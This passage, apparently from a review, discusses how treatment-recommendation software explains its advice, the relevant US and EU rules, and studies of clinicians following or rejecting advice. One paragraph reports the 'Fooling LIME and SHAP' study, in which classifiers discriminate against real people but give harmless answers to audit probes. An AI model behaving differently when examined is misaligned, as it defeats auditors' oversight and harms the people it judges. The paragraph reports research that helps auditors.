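The choice of reference patient can also hide the reason. If the reference patient had normal kidney function too, both patients would benefit by 6 points, and all three attributions in the bottom row would be zero, even the one for kidney function, the only characteristic that matters. Rago and colleagues compare each person with a healthy 40-year-old of the same sex. That is sensible for cancer risk, but a healthy reference patient would be a poor choice for this drug. Developers could use a sample of past patients instead. If half of them had poor kidney function, the sample's average benefit would be 3 points, and the explanation would attribute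 the other 3 to kidney function.

### Disagreement between methods

The second method that Rago and colleagues tested, Occlusion-1, changes one characteristic at a time to its reference value. In the lactate example, normal lactate would lower the risk from 24% to 14%, so lactate gets 10 points. A younger age would lower it to 16%, so age gets 8. The total is 18 points, but the patient's risk is only 14 points above the reference. The totals differ because the 4 points that require both characteristics are counted twice.

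The discrepancy can be much larger in a real model. One of the fictitious patients in the QCancer study is a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion, difficulty swallowing and loss of appetite. The model estimates her risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer at 31.9%. Occlusion-1 attributes these changes in risk to her characteristics:

| Characteristic | Points |
|---|---|
| Difficulty swallowing | +30.8 |
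| Age | +28.7 |
| Indigestion | +22.1 |
| Heavy smoking | +17.7 |
| Loss of appetite | +11.3 |
| Body mass index | −2.2 |

These add up to 108 points, more than three times her total risk. SHAP picked out the same six characteristics but gave them very different values. Both sets of figures are correct, but Occlusion-1 shows how far the prediction would move if a single entry changed, while SHAP divides up the whole difference between her prediction and the reference patient's. A doctor who reads the Occlusion-1 figures as shares of the risk will misunderstand the model.

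Two equally accurate models can also give different attributions for the same patient. If two blood tests nearly always rise and fall together, one model may rely on the first and the other on the second. Their predictions will be almost identical, but their explanations will highlight different tests. Neither explanation shows which test, if either, matters biologically.

### Attributions and causes

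In the text version in the QCancer study, loss of appetite "increased this risk" by 11.287%. If the patient has a tumour, it has probably reduced her appetite, but the wording, taken literally, suggests that she could lower her risk by eating more. The attribution shows how heavily the model relies on her loss of appetite as a clue.

In sepsis, a model can likewise give lactate 8 points without any evidence that lowering it would save the patient. To estimate the effect of changing a patient characteristic, researchers need the same assumptions as for estimating the effect of a treatment, including no hidden confounding.

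Explaining the benefit instead of the risk doesn't remove this problem. Suppose clinicians gave drug B to frail patients only when their kidney function was poor, and nobody recorded frailty. B would look less effective in patients with poor kidney function, even if it worked equally well in everyone. A faithful attribution would show kidney function as the reason for the recommendation, because the model uses it, but the reason would be wrong.

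### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the patient's record that would change the recommendation. Researchers also use "counterfactual" for the outcome under a treatment the patient did not receive, but here the change is to the patient's characteristics.

Suppose the software recommends drug B when a patient's eGFR, an estimate of kidney function from a blood test, is 60 or higher, and this patient's is 62. The explanation might be that the software would have recommended drug A at 59. This is useful because two tests on the same person can easily differ by three units, so the clinician could repeat the test before prescribing.

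Which change is smallest depends on how the developer measures size. In a model with more inputs, the advice might also switch to A if the patient were four years older. The developer has to decide whether four years is a bigger change than three units of eGFR, so two programs could give different but true counterfactual explanations of the same model. Showing several would give the clinician a better idea of what the recommendation depends on.

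Rago and colleagues suggest that Occlusion-1 is "actionable" because it shows how changing an entry would alter the prediction, but clinicians cannot change some entries, such as a patient's age.

A counterfactual explanation that suggests a possible change can be worse than one that suggests an impossible change, because someone might try it. In PREDICT, the cardiovascular risk model, changing one woman's entry to "no medication" lowered her predicted risk. A counterfactual explanation could therefore report that her risk would be lower if she were not taking blood pressure drugs, which would describe the model accurately but be dangerous as medical advice.

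### Similar past patients

Doctors often reason from earlier cases, and some software supports this by showing a few past patients. The developer can choose patients who resemble the current one, or those whose records most influenced the model. Nagendran and colleagues used a version of the second method, showing the three most influential training examples. The doctors in their study rated this explanation 1.4 out of 4, and it was the only one of the four they rated significantly below explanations in general.

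Earlier patients who resemble the current one may have had little influence on the recommendation. A regression model summarises all patients in a set of coefficients, and it might make the same recommendation even if the displayed patients had never been in the records. A causal forest's estimate does depend directly on earlier patients, each of whom has a weight. Showing the patients with the largest weights would describe part of the calculation, but three patients might account for very little of it.

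Three outcomes are also far too few to compare drugs. If 20% of patients like this one do badly on A and 14% on B, the chance that three patients all do well is 51% on A and 64% on B, so a display of three successes is more likely than not for either drug. The patients may also differ in ways that nobody recorded, such as frailty.

A count of similar patients reveals poor overlap better than a feature attribution, which looks the same however few patients took the drug. If the records contain 400 similar patients on drug A and only two on drug B, the clinician can see at once that the estimate for B rests on little data.

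### Differences in estimated value

A policy-learning system can report how far the value of its recommended action exceeds the values of the alternatives. In the earlier sepsis example, the two actions had values of 59.4 and 52.4, a difference of 7. A clinician cannot tell whether that difference is large without converting it to mortality. Survival was worth +100 and death −100, so each percentage point of mortality corresponds to 2 points of value. Ignoring the small discount for later rewards, a difference of 7 means mortality would be about 3.5 percentage points lower with the recommended action.

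Nagendran and colleagues included a sentence of this kind among their four explanations. In a real system, it would faithfully explain why the software ranked one dose first and show when the ranking was nearly a tie. If the difference were only 0.4, the clinician could reasonably choose the second dose for some other reason.

The difference gives no medical reason for the higher value, and the value itself may be wrong. If the recommended dose looks good because all five patients who received it happened to survive, the explanation will show a large advantage. The calculation also assumes that all later doses follow the policy, so the advantage may disappear if the doctor on the next shift ignores the software.

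Another explanation in the same experiment gave the predicted change in short-term mortality after a change in dose. This is easier to understand than a value. But the AI Clinician learned to maximise survival at 90 days, so a forecast of short-term mortality would not be the reason for its choice. A dose could improve one of these outcomes and worsen the other.

### Models simple enough to read

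Some models need no separate explanation. A rule list for the two drugs might be:

1. If eGFR is below 60, recommend A.
2. Otherwise, if the patient is over 80 and takes a diuretic, recommend A.
3. Otherwise, recommend B.

A clinician reads down a rule list and stops at the first rule that applies. A small decision tree works similarly, but its questions branch. Both are completely faithful because the explanation is the model. A clinician can reproduce the recommendation by hand, see that it depends on a result such as eGFR, and work out what would happen if that result were wrong.

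But readers can still draw the wrong conclusions. The second rule could be there because B harms older people on diuretics or because doctors gave B to the sickest of them, and the list doesn't show which. Patients with an eGFR of 59 and 61 may have almost the same expected benefit, but the cut-off gives them opposite advice and so suggests a sharp difference between them. A characteristic that isn't on the list may also matter. If older patients tend to have worse kidney function, a rule about kidney function may partly stand in for age.

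Models become harder to read as they grow. A decision tree with three levels of yes-or-no questions has at most eight endpoints, but one with ten levels can have 1,024. The diabetes model of Dennis and colleagues is a single regression whose coefficients anyone can inspect. But each of its nine characteristics can have a different influence for each of five drug classes. That makes 45 influences to keep in mind, so few clinicians could work out a recommendation without a computer.

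Developers sometimes keep a complex model, fit a small decision tree to imitate it, and present the tree as the explanation. This explanation can also be unfaithful to the model. If the tree and the model agree for 95% of patients, then for one patient in 20 the tree gives reasons for a recommendation that the model did not make.

### Readable models, validation or audit

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin uses this gap to argue against explaining complex models at all. She points out that an explanation that matched the model in every case would make the model unnecessary. A simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the user can't tell which.

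Rudin also argues that, when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised variables, readable models are often as accurate as less readable ones, or nearly so, contrary to common belief. In one of her examples, from criminal justice, a list of three rules using only age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial program that may use more than 130 factors.

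That is a comparison of predictions, and a readable model can predict outcomes well but still misestimate the benefit of treatment. Logistic regression did this in the depression trial that Efthimiou and colleagues analysed. Gradient boosting, which combines many trees and is much harder to read, did better. This was only one trial, but it shows that developers need to compare models on predicted benefit before choosing the readable one. Rule lists are also hard to apply to free text, such as the clinical notes that SAFER uses.

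Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that current explanation methods can't justify a decision about a single patient and that developers should concentrate on thorough validation. In their best-known example, a heat map highlights the part of an X-ray that influenced a diagnostic model but doesn't show what the model detected there. Doctors tend to assume it was whatever they would have looked for themselves. Similarly, an attribution of 8 points to "lactate" doesn't show whether the model used the level, the trend or the number of tests.

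Doctors already accept some treatments without a full explanation. For example, they prescribe paracetamol because trials have shown that it relieves pain, though researchers still don't fully understand how it works.

However, treatment recommenders are much harder to validate than systems that read X-rays. Even a trial of 1,000 patients gives only a rough check of predicted benefits, and off-policy evaluation may depend on a handful of survivors. A validated recommender can also be wrong about a patient whose blood test was taken during a passing illness. These are good reasons to want more than validation, but they don't make an unfaithful explanation more informative. The difficulty of checking recommenders against records is better seen as a reason to run randomised trials.

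A third position is that explanations are useful for auditing a model and for contesting its advice, even if they can't justify a single decision. Ghassemi and colleagues accept their use for auditing. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana and colleagues, 2015) describes how an audit uncovered the asthma problem in the pneumonia data. A neural network had made the most accurate predictions, but a readable model trained on the same data contained a rule that asthma lowered the risk of death. The developers suspected that the network had learned the same pattern and decided that the network was too risky to use on patients. An auditor with access to a model can test such a suspicion by changing the asthma entry in thousands of patient records and seeing how the predictions change.

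To contest a recommendation, a clinician or patient needs to know what information it was based on. If someone has recorded a weight of 27 kg instead of 72 kg, a plain list of the inputs may be enough to reveal the mistake. With 48 inputs, as in the AI Clinician, an attribution could help the clinician decide which ones to check first.

Audits that rely on attributions can miss a fault. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), using data from criminal justice and lending. LIME and SHAP probe a model with artificial combinations of characteristics, many of which no real person would have. The researchers built classifiers that discriminated by race or sex against real people but recognised the artificial cases and gave harmless answers to them. The explanations often failed to name the characteristic that decided the outcome. A treatment recommender is unlikely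 to contain such a trick, but its behaviour on impossible patients may still be a poor guide to its behaviour on real ones.

For a recommender that uses a few dozen routine measurements, it would be sensible to follow Rudin's advice and fit a readable model first. Developers could then replace it only if a complex model predicts benefit better in held-out trial data. Either model needs the validation that Ghassemi and colleagues ask for, because a clinician can understand a rule perfectly and still be misled by it. Testing whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions requires separate experiments.

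### The independent-review test in US law

In the US, the information that accompanies a recommendation can determine whether the software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software that meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information such as test results and guidelines, and must support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Fourth, professionals must be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Software that fails a criterion is still legal, but the rules for medical devices apply to it.

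The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets these criteria in guidance that it revised twice in January 2026. The version in force, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January and is not legally binding. For independent review, the FDA recommends that developers:

- state the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- identify the medical information it requires and explain how to obtain it
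- describe in plain language how they built the algorithm, what data they used and how it performed in clinical studies
- show relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected values

Software that uses machine learning can still be exempt from regulation as a device. Two of the FDA's examples show how much depends on the supporting information the software provides, regardless of how accurately it ranks treatments. One program ranks cancer treatments and the other ranks depression treatments, both by the outcomes reported in a database of clinical studies. The cancer program can be exempt because it gives clinicians the full study reports, shows the basis of the ranking and identifies the studies that best match the patient. The depression program is a device because it provides neither the full reports nor the best-matching studies.

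Another example is software that recommends follow-up, not treatment, after a mammogram. It fails the test partly because clinicians can't see the key variables that influenced its recommendations. A feature attribution might show them those variables, but in its four recommendations the FDA doesn't ask for evidence that such an explanation is faithful to the model.

Software for urgent decisions can't pass the test, because the FDA considers it unlikely that a clinician would have time to review the basis of the advice. The FDA also warns that over-reliance on automated suggestions increases under time pressure. Its examples of devices include software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm. The AI Clinician and OVISS, which advise on drugs for unstable patients every few hours or every hour, would almost certainly be devices too. Software that uses a hospital patient's daily blood tests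 to suggest several options for intravenous fluids could be exempt.

The guidance also affects how many options a recommender should show. Software that issues a specific treatment directive fails the third criterion, but software that gives a ranked list of options can pass. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules when software names a single treatment because only one is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other criteria. If drugs A and B are both reasonable, a recommender that names only B could lose its exemption, while one that ranks B above A might keep it.

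In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, the technology behind language models. The paper sets no new requirements, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), which still treats the January guidance as current.

### EU duties from 2028

The EU's AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment under EU device law, as software that informs treatment decisions normally does. High-risk systems must meet requirements on transparency and human oversight, and providing an explanation does not exempt them.

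Article 13, on transparency, requires developers to design the system so that users can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations and known risks and, where applicable, include information that helps users explain the output. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or override its output. Neither article prescribes an explanation method, such as Shapley values, or requires a readable model.

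These duties do not yet apply to treatment recommenders. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) explains that an amendment gives makers of medical devices another 12 months to comply, until 2 August 2028. The amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026). It also limits some of the Act's requirements where device law already gives equal or better protection. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which requirements, so the final duties for recommenders may be narrower than the two articles suggest.

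Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* points out that products already on sale at the 2028 deadline will have to meet the new requirements only if their design changes substantially afterwards. The amendment does not define a substantial change. In 2030, a hospital could therefore still be using a recommender that has never had to comply with either article.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. This right covers a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes triaging emergency patients but not treatment recommendations in general. Most patients whose doctors use a recommender will therefore have no right under the Act to an explanation of its advice.

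## How clinicians follow, adjust or ignore advice

Letting clinicians override recommendations makes treatment safer only if they override the bad ones. They may also follow only part of a recommendation, which is easy when it covers several drugs, doses and times.

### Reliance and trust

Reliance is what people do with advice. It can go wrong in two ways:

| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician rejects the advice |
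|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Automation bias is a common cause of over-reliance. It is the tendency to accept a computer's output without looking for evidence against it or giving such evidence enough weight.

Clinicians usually report their trust in a recommender through a questionnaire. A doctor may distrust a recommender but still follow it at the end of a long shift, or trust it but overrule it because the patient looks sicker than the blood tests suggest. A high trust score therefore doesn't show that clinicians follow the advice, let alone that they follow it at the right times.

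### The weight of advice

When the advice is a number, researchers can measure reliance by how far the decision moves towards it:

weight of advice = (final decision − initial decision) ÷ (advice − initial decision)

Suppose a doctor plans to give fluids at 100 ml/h, the software recommends 200, and the doctor settles on 150. The weight of advice is (150 − 100) ÷ (200 − 100) = 0.5. A score of 0 means the doctor kept to the original plan, and 1 means the doctor adopted the advice in full. Whether the change helped the patient depends on the best dose:

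| Best dose | Error before advice | Error after advice | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ml/h | 100 | 50 | Helpful |
| 150 ml/h | 50 | 0 | Helpful |
| 125 ml/h | 25 | 25 | None |
| 100 ml/h | 0 | 50 | Harmful |
| 50 ml/h | 50 | 100 | Harmful |

The score is 0.5 in every row, and averaging it over many patients doesn't solve the problem. If half of the advice is right, a doctor who adopts all the right advice and none of the wrong advice averages 0.5. So does a doctor who always moves halfway towards the advice, and so does one who adopts only the wrong advice. Acceptance rates have the same weakness, so neither measure shows whether a recommender is safe unless researchers report it separately for right and wrong advice.

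The formula also needs an initial decision, and many systems show their advice before the doctor has made one. Researchers can ask for a decision first, but a doctor who has committed to one may be less willing to change it. They can instead compare decisions made with and without advice.

### Four responses to sepsis advice

Sivaraman and colleagues made that comparison with 24 intensive care clinicians and a rebuilt version of the AI Clinician. Each clinician thought aloud while deciding on treatment for four patients from past records, the first without advice and the other three with it. They chose whether to increase, reduce or maintain the dose of fluids and of vasopressors. The researchers deliberately picked moments when the system's advice differed from what clinicians had most often done for similar patients.

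Clinicians made the recommended choice for both treatments in about 42% of decisions with advice, compared with 33% without it, so much of the agreement was probably coincidence. About 30 of the 72 decisions with advice matched it, and in about 24 of those, most senior doctors had made the same choice without seeing the advice. The 33% is a rough baseline because it comes from only 24 decisions.

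The recordings were more informative. The researchers sorted the clinicians into four groups by how the advice had affected their reasoning:

| Pattern | Clinicians | Decisions with advice | Advice had no effect | Accepted in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| Negotiate | 12 | 36 | 18 | 6 |
| Consider | 3 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Rely | 2 | 6 | 0 | 3 |

Clinicians who negotiated accepted some parts of a recommendation and rejected, changed or postponed others. One agreed that a patient might need a vasopressor but wanted to give fluids first and wait a couple of hours. Another accepted the vasopressor, then noticed that the patient had received no fluids and added some. Those who considered the advice either took all of it, usually when they were unsure, or made their own decision. Those who relied on it accepted at least part of every recommendation.

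Ignored advice could still affect clinicians. Some felt reassured when it agreed with them, but more often it disagreed and made them doubt a decision they still made. When clinicians saw an explanation in the form of a chart of the patient characteristics behind the advice, they rated the advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale but agreed with it no more often.

Sivaraman and colleagues consider negotiation the closest of the four patterns to appropriate reliance, because clinicians who negotiated considered several options and could override part of a recommendation for a specific reason. This is plausible, but a clinician who negotiates can still keep the wrong part of a recommendation, and the study couldn't test the claim because nobody knew the best treatment for these patients.

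### What partial acceptance does to a policy

Suppose a policy recommends less fluid together with a vasopressor. Mortality is 20% on the usual fluids alone, 16% on the recommended combination, and 25% if the doctor reduces the fluids but postpones the vasopressor. When the doctor follows only that part of a good recommendation, the patient is worse off than if the doctor had received no advice. The developers' estimate of 16% applies only to the full combination, so it doesn't show this risk.

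Later decisions matter too, because the AI Clinician's values assume that later doses follow its policy. In the earlier example, the action worth 59.4 led to a state worth 70 for 80% of patients and to one worth 20 for the rest, and the alternative was worth 52.4. Suppose the state worth 20 is worth only −20 when doctors choose the later doses themselves, while the state worth 70 is unaffected. The value of the first action becomes:

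0.99 × (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × (−20)) = 51.5

The alternative is now better, so the software is recommending the wrong action given the treatment the patient will actually receive. This can happen even when doctors accept most recommendations. If they follow each recommendation in full 90% of the time, independently at each step, only 15% of patients with an 18-step record will receive the whole policy.

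Partial acceptance also makes a recommender harder to test in practice. Two clinicians in the study suggested checking whether patients did better when doctors accepted the advice. That comparison could make useless advice look beneficial, because participants were more willing to accept unexpected advice when the patient seemed stable, and stable patients tend to do better anyway. Randomly selecting the patients whose doctors see the advice would avoid that bias, but a disappointing result could mean either that the advice was poor or that doctors rarely followed it. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to record which parts of each recommendation doctors followed, and when.

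Sivaraman and colleagues suggest designing the software around negotiation. It could compare starting two treatments at once to starting one and waiting, a choice clinicians were already making. It could also recommend only a general strategy, such as fluids without vasopressors, unless the exact dose is known to affect survival.

### When patients' results contradict the advice

A clinician who uses a recommender for months might learn from patients' results that its advice is poor. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.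 In fact, the drug worked equally well in both groups in the first experiment and didn't work at all in the second.

| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Correct effectiveness rating, from 0 to 100 | 50 | 0 |
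| Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 70 | 68 |
| Average rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51 | 47 |

In the first experiment, physicians withheld a useful drug from 44% of the patients with the less favourable label. The label was also self-fulfilling, because "highly sensitive" patients received the drug more often and so recovered more often (about 65%, compared with 48% of the others). A physician who compared recoveries in the two groups would have concluded that the AI system was right. The physician had to look at treated and untreated patients separately to discover the error.

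The physicians' overestimates in the second experiment are harder to excuse, because the average physician left about 25 patients untreated, and about 18 of them would have recovered. With so few patients, a physician's own estimate of the drug's effect would typically be off by about 12 percentage points through chance, but the average ratings were too high by 68 and 47 points. In both experiments, the rating for "highly sensitive" patients was close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Many physicians may therefore have judged the drug by how often treated patients recovered and ignored how often untreated patients did.

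After seeing all 60 patients in the first experiment, physicians rated the AI system's reliability 3.65 out of 5 on average. But neither this rating nor their general attitude to AI significantly affected how often they gave the drug to either group. The researchers didn't ask about reliability in the second experiment.

The physicians had only the label and the results, with no medical history or tests, and nobody told them whether the AI system had been validated. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to it may therefore have been reasonable. The experiments also do not show that a label from an AI system is more persuasive than one from another source. Members of the public had made the same mistakes in the team's previous study, which did not describe the classification as coming from AI. Real practice is harder in one respect, because clinicians may wait months for a result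 and see few similar patients in that time.

### Experience, time and workflow

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) examined how closely clinicians check AICare, software in use at hospitals in China. AICare predicts the risk of death in dialysis patients and of preterm birth in women carrying more than one baby. It does not choose treatments, so the study is only indirect evidence about treatment recommenders. Sixteen participants, including nurses and medical students, each assessed five cases with AICare and five without.

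In screen recordings of 12 participants, those classed as senior checked points on the patient's risk curve 2.1 times on average, compared with 0.6 times for juniors. Seniors took longer per case with AICare than without it (132 seconds versus 114), while juniors were faster with it (75 seconds versus 111), but neither difference was statistically significant. Zhu and colleagues conclude that experts test the system's reasoning, while novices use it to structure their own.

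That conclusion rests on only three juniors. The paper defines juniors as people with up to five years' experience, but its list of participants shows only one such person at the hospital where all three worked. The other two were probably nurses with more than a decade of experience, so the difference may reflect profession as much as seniority. Sivaraman and colleagues saw no clear link between the sepsis clinicians' seniority and the four patterns. Both clinicians who relied on the advice were senior doctors.

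Participants' confidence rose from 3.3 to 3.7 out of 5 with AICare, but their accuracy did not clearly improve. The researchers analysed accuracy for eight participants. Seniors were right in 20 of 25 cases with AICare and 14 of 25 without it, while juniors were right in 9 of 15 with it and 11 of 15 without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. Clinicians who become more confident without becoming more accurate may be less likely to ask a colleague or order another test.

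Advice also has to fit the way clinicians work. Several sepsis clinicians wouldn't commit to a risky treatment for the AI Clinician's full four-hour step. They preferred to give fluids and check the response within an hour or two. Eleven of the 24 wanted more bedside information, such as an ultrasound scan or the effect of raising the patient's legs, which can show whether fluids are likely to help. The software had no access to such results. The review *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In* found 13 studies that reported practical problems such as excessive clicks, pop-up alerts and poor links to the patient record.

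### What clinicians say and what they do

The same review found 18 studies in which between 64% and 86% of respondents said that physicians who disagreed with an AI recommendation would keep to their own judgement or consult a senior colleague. The physicians in the experiments of Vinas and colleagues mostly failed to notice that the AI system was wrong, and clinicians' willingness to overrule bad advice offers little protection if they can't recognise it.

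Clinicians who approve of a recommender won't necessarily use it. *Leveraging artificial intelligence for evidence‐based recommendations in uterine fibroid therapy* reports a survey of gynaecologists at a German hospital about an AI-generated treatment algorithm. Only three rated its quality as low, but just 15 of about 40 said they would be likely to use it in routine care, and 17 would recommend it to colleagues.

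Clinicians also differ in when they want advice. In interviews for *Nothing works without the doctor*, some physicians who had tried a decision-support system said they started from its output. Many others preferred to complete their own assessment and then use the system to question it. When they couldn't follow the system's reasoning, they often went back to their own view.

Interviews are better at revealing what clinicians find missing. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) showed 16 HIV care staff in South Carolina a mock-up displaying the risk that treatment would fail to control the virus. The staff said that patients' social circumstances were central to how they judged risk, and that their trust would depend on experience with the system. Only four of the staff were physicians. The risks on screen were illustrative, so the study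 couldn't show how anyone would act on a real prediction. In the Netherlands, Mingels (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts. The clinicians wanted to know how to use and act on an output, while the experts put more emphasis on technical details and performance figures.

Clinicians' preferences about explanations should be interpreted with similar caution. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026), 15 German cardiovascular professionals compared three explanations of one predicted risk of worsening heart failure. Most preferred SHAP because they found its chart intuitive. They valued counterfactual explanations for suggesting what to do, though such suggestions can be unsafe to follow. They found the third type, a short rule that was enough to produce the prediction, too superficial. The interviews did not test whether any of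 the explanations improved their decisions.

In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) asked 14 Australian intensive care doctors and nurses about conflicting explanations. The participants saw correct alerts about deteriorating patients, for which two explanation methods gave different reasons or ranked the same reason differently. Few were concerned about the differences as long as the alert was accurate, because they would examine the patient anyway. They also expected to need explanations less as they became familiar with a system.

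An alert only has to bring a clinician to the bedside, where the clinician can check it. A wrong dose recommendation is harder to check, and conflicting reasons might be the only sign of a problem. One senior doctor in the study by Rahman and colleagues would let software decide which patients to see first, but would not trust it to choose drugs or doses.

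## Whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice

The main safety argument for explanations is that a clinician who can't check a recommended dose at the bedside might still reject it if the reasons given for it look wrong. In several experiments, clinicians received advice with explanations, but most of these experiments lack a comparison that would show whether the explanations made decisions safer.

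### A test for a safety benefit

An explanation might simply make clinicians more willing to follow advice, good or bad. It helps them tell good advice from bad only if it raises acceptance of right advice more than acceptance of wrong advice:

benefit = change in acceptance of right advice − change in acceptance of wrong advice

Each change is the acceptance rate with the explanation minus the rate without it. Suppose a developer tries out two explanations, a chart and a short text:

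| | No explanation | Chart | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 60% | 70% | 62% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 30% | 45% | 20% |
| Benefit | | 10 − 15 = −5 points | 2 − (−10) = +12 points |

The chart would look better in a study that included only correct advice, because it raises acceptance by 10 points instead of 2. If 90% of the software's advice is correct, the chart would also lead to more correct decisions overall. But telling clinicians to follow the software more often could have the same effect, and patients for whom the software is wrong would be in more danger.

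To measure the benefit of explanations, researchers need to include some wrong advice, because otherwise they can't detect over-reliance. They also need to show some of the advice without an explanation, so that they can separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice.

These studies also need many decisions, because the benefit depends on four acceptance rates, each with its own sampling error. If clinicians accept about half of the advice and their decisions are independent, a study needs about 780 decisions for each rate, or 3,100 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of 10 percentage points.

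### Wrong advice on antidepressants

One treatment experiment included wrong advice and advice without an explanation. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose an antidepressant for each of 17 written patient cases. Five experts had rated 24 antidepressants for each case as the best choice (1), a fair choice (0.5) or a poor one (0). A clinician's accuracy score was the experts' most common rating of the chosen drug, averaged over cases.

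Five of the vignettes came without advice. The other 12 came with simulated advice that the researchers presented as the output of machine-learning models. The advice named a drug the experts rated best in eight of these vignettes and a poor one in four. For example, the wrong advice for a patient with hypertensive heart disease was venlafaxine, which is a less preferred choice for such patients under guidelines. Clinicians also saw a list of the top five drugs. When the advice was wrong, only the first drug on the list was a poor choice, so they still saw reasonable alternatives.

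The advice came with no explanation or with one of three kinds. A placebo explanation stated only that the advice was based on the patient's diagnosis codes. A feature-based explanation highlighted four aspects of the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction. A third kind listed relevant prescribing rules, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia. Without advice, the clinicians' average score was 0.357. With advice, the scores were:

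| Explanation | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Patient features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |
| All four conditions | 0.384 | 0.299 |

Wrong advice lowered scores significantly compared with both right advice and no advice. Right advice did not raise scores significantly compared with no advice. When the types of explanation were analyzed separately, the only significant difference was between wrong advice with patient features (0.262) and no advice (0.357).

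Jacobs and colleagues conclude that explanations can make over-reliance worse. That conclusion requires a difference between wrong advice with patient features (0.262) and wrong advice with no explanation (0.298), but the difference was not significant. It is −0.036, with a 95% interval of about −0.10 to 0.03 when estimated from the published intervals and treating all the answers as independent. This result is compatible with the explanation causing extra harm, having no effect, or helping slightly.

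Adding the changes in accuracy applies the safety test to these scores, since a useful explanation should raise accuracy whether the advice is right or wrong. The sum for patient features is 0.003 − 0.036 = −0.033, with an interval from about −0.12 to 0.05. The sum for prescribing rules is −0.004 + 0.029 = 0.025, with an interval from about −0.06 to 0.11. Both intervals include zero, so even with 220 clinicians, the experiment couldn't establish whether either explanation helped.

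Clinicians averaged 0.356 with advice, almost exactly their unaided score, although always choosing the top recommendation would have given them 0.667. Correct advice raised the average by 0.027 and wrong advice lowered it by 0.058, but correct advice was twice as common, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. If these effects held elsewhere, a recommender would have to be right in more than about two-thirds of cases to improve prescribing.

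The clinicians' confidence stayed between 3.6 and 3.7 out of 5 whether they saw right advice, wrong advice or none. Clinicians most familiar with machine learning rated the recommendations as more useful than others did, but chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% among those with no familiarity. The most familiar group also tended to have lower accuracy scores.

### Doses in intensive care

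Nagendran and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to set the next hour's doses of fluid and vasopressor for patients from past records. Each doctor saw only the patient's data in some cases, and in others also saw the doses other doctors had given to similar patients, the AI Clinician's recommended doses, or those recommended doses with an explanation.

Plain advice changed the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml/h compared with doctors who saw only the patient's data, and explained advice changed it by 85 ml/h. Both kinds of advice changed the vasopressor dose by an average of 0.05 µg/kg/min. The advice clearly affected prescribing, but there was no sign that the explanation added anything. Seeing other doctors' doses changed the fluid dose by 70 ml/h, which wasn't significant. These figures measure only the size of the change, so a doctor who moved away from the advice counts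 the same as one who moved towards it.

Nobody knew the best doses for these patients, so the researchers couldn't label any recommendation as right or wrong. Equal shifts could hide a benefit, if the explanation led doctors to follow more of the good advice and less of the bad, or harm, if it did the opposite.

The explanation was also weak for this purpose. It listed the five characteristics in which the patient was most typical of the state the AI Clinician had assigned them to. This could show a doctor why the software had placed the patient in that state, but not why it recommended a particular dose for such patients. Some doctors said the characteristics didn't seem physiologically plausible. How useful doctors found the explanations was not clearly related to how closely they followed the explained advice.

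In a 2024 eye-tracking study by Nagendran and colleagues, 19 doctors each assessed a mannequin in six scenarios and chose doses, which they could change after seeing the advice and explanations on a large screen. In two scenarios, the advice was a dangerously extreme overdose or underdose.

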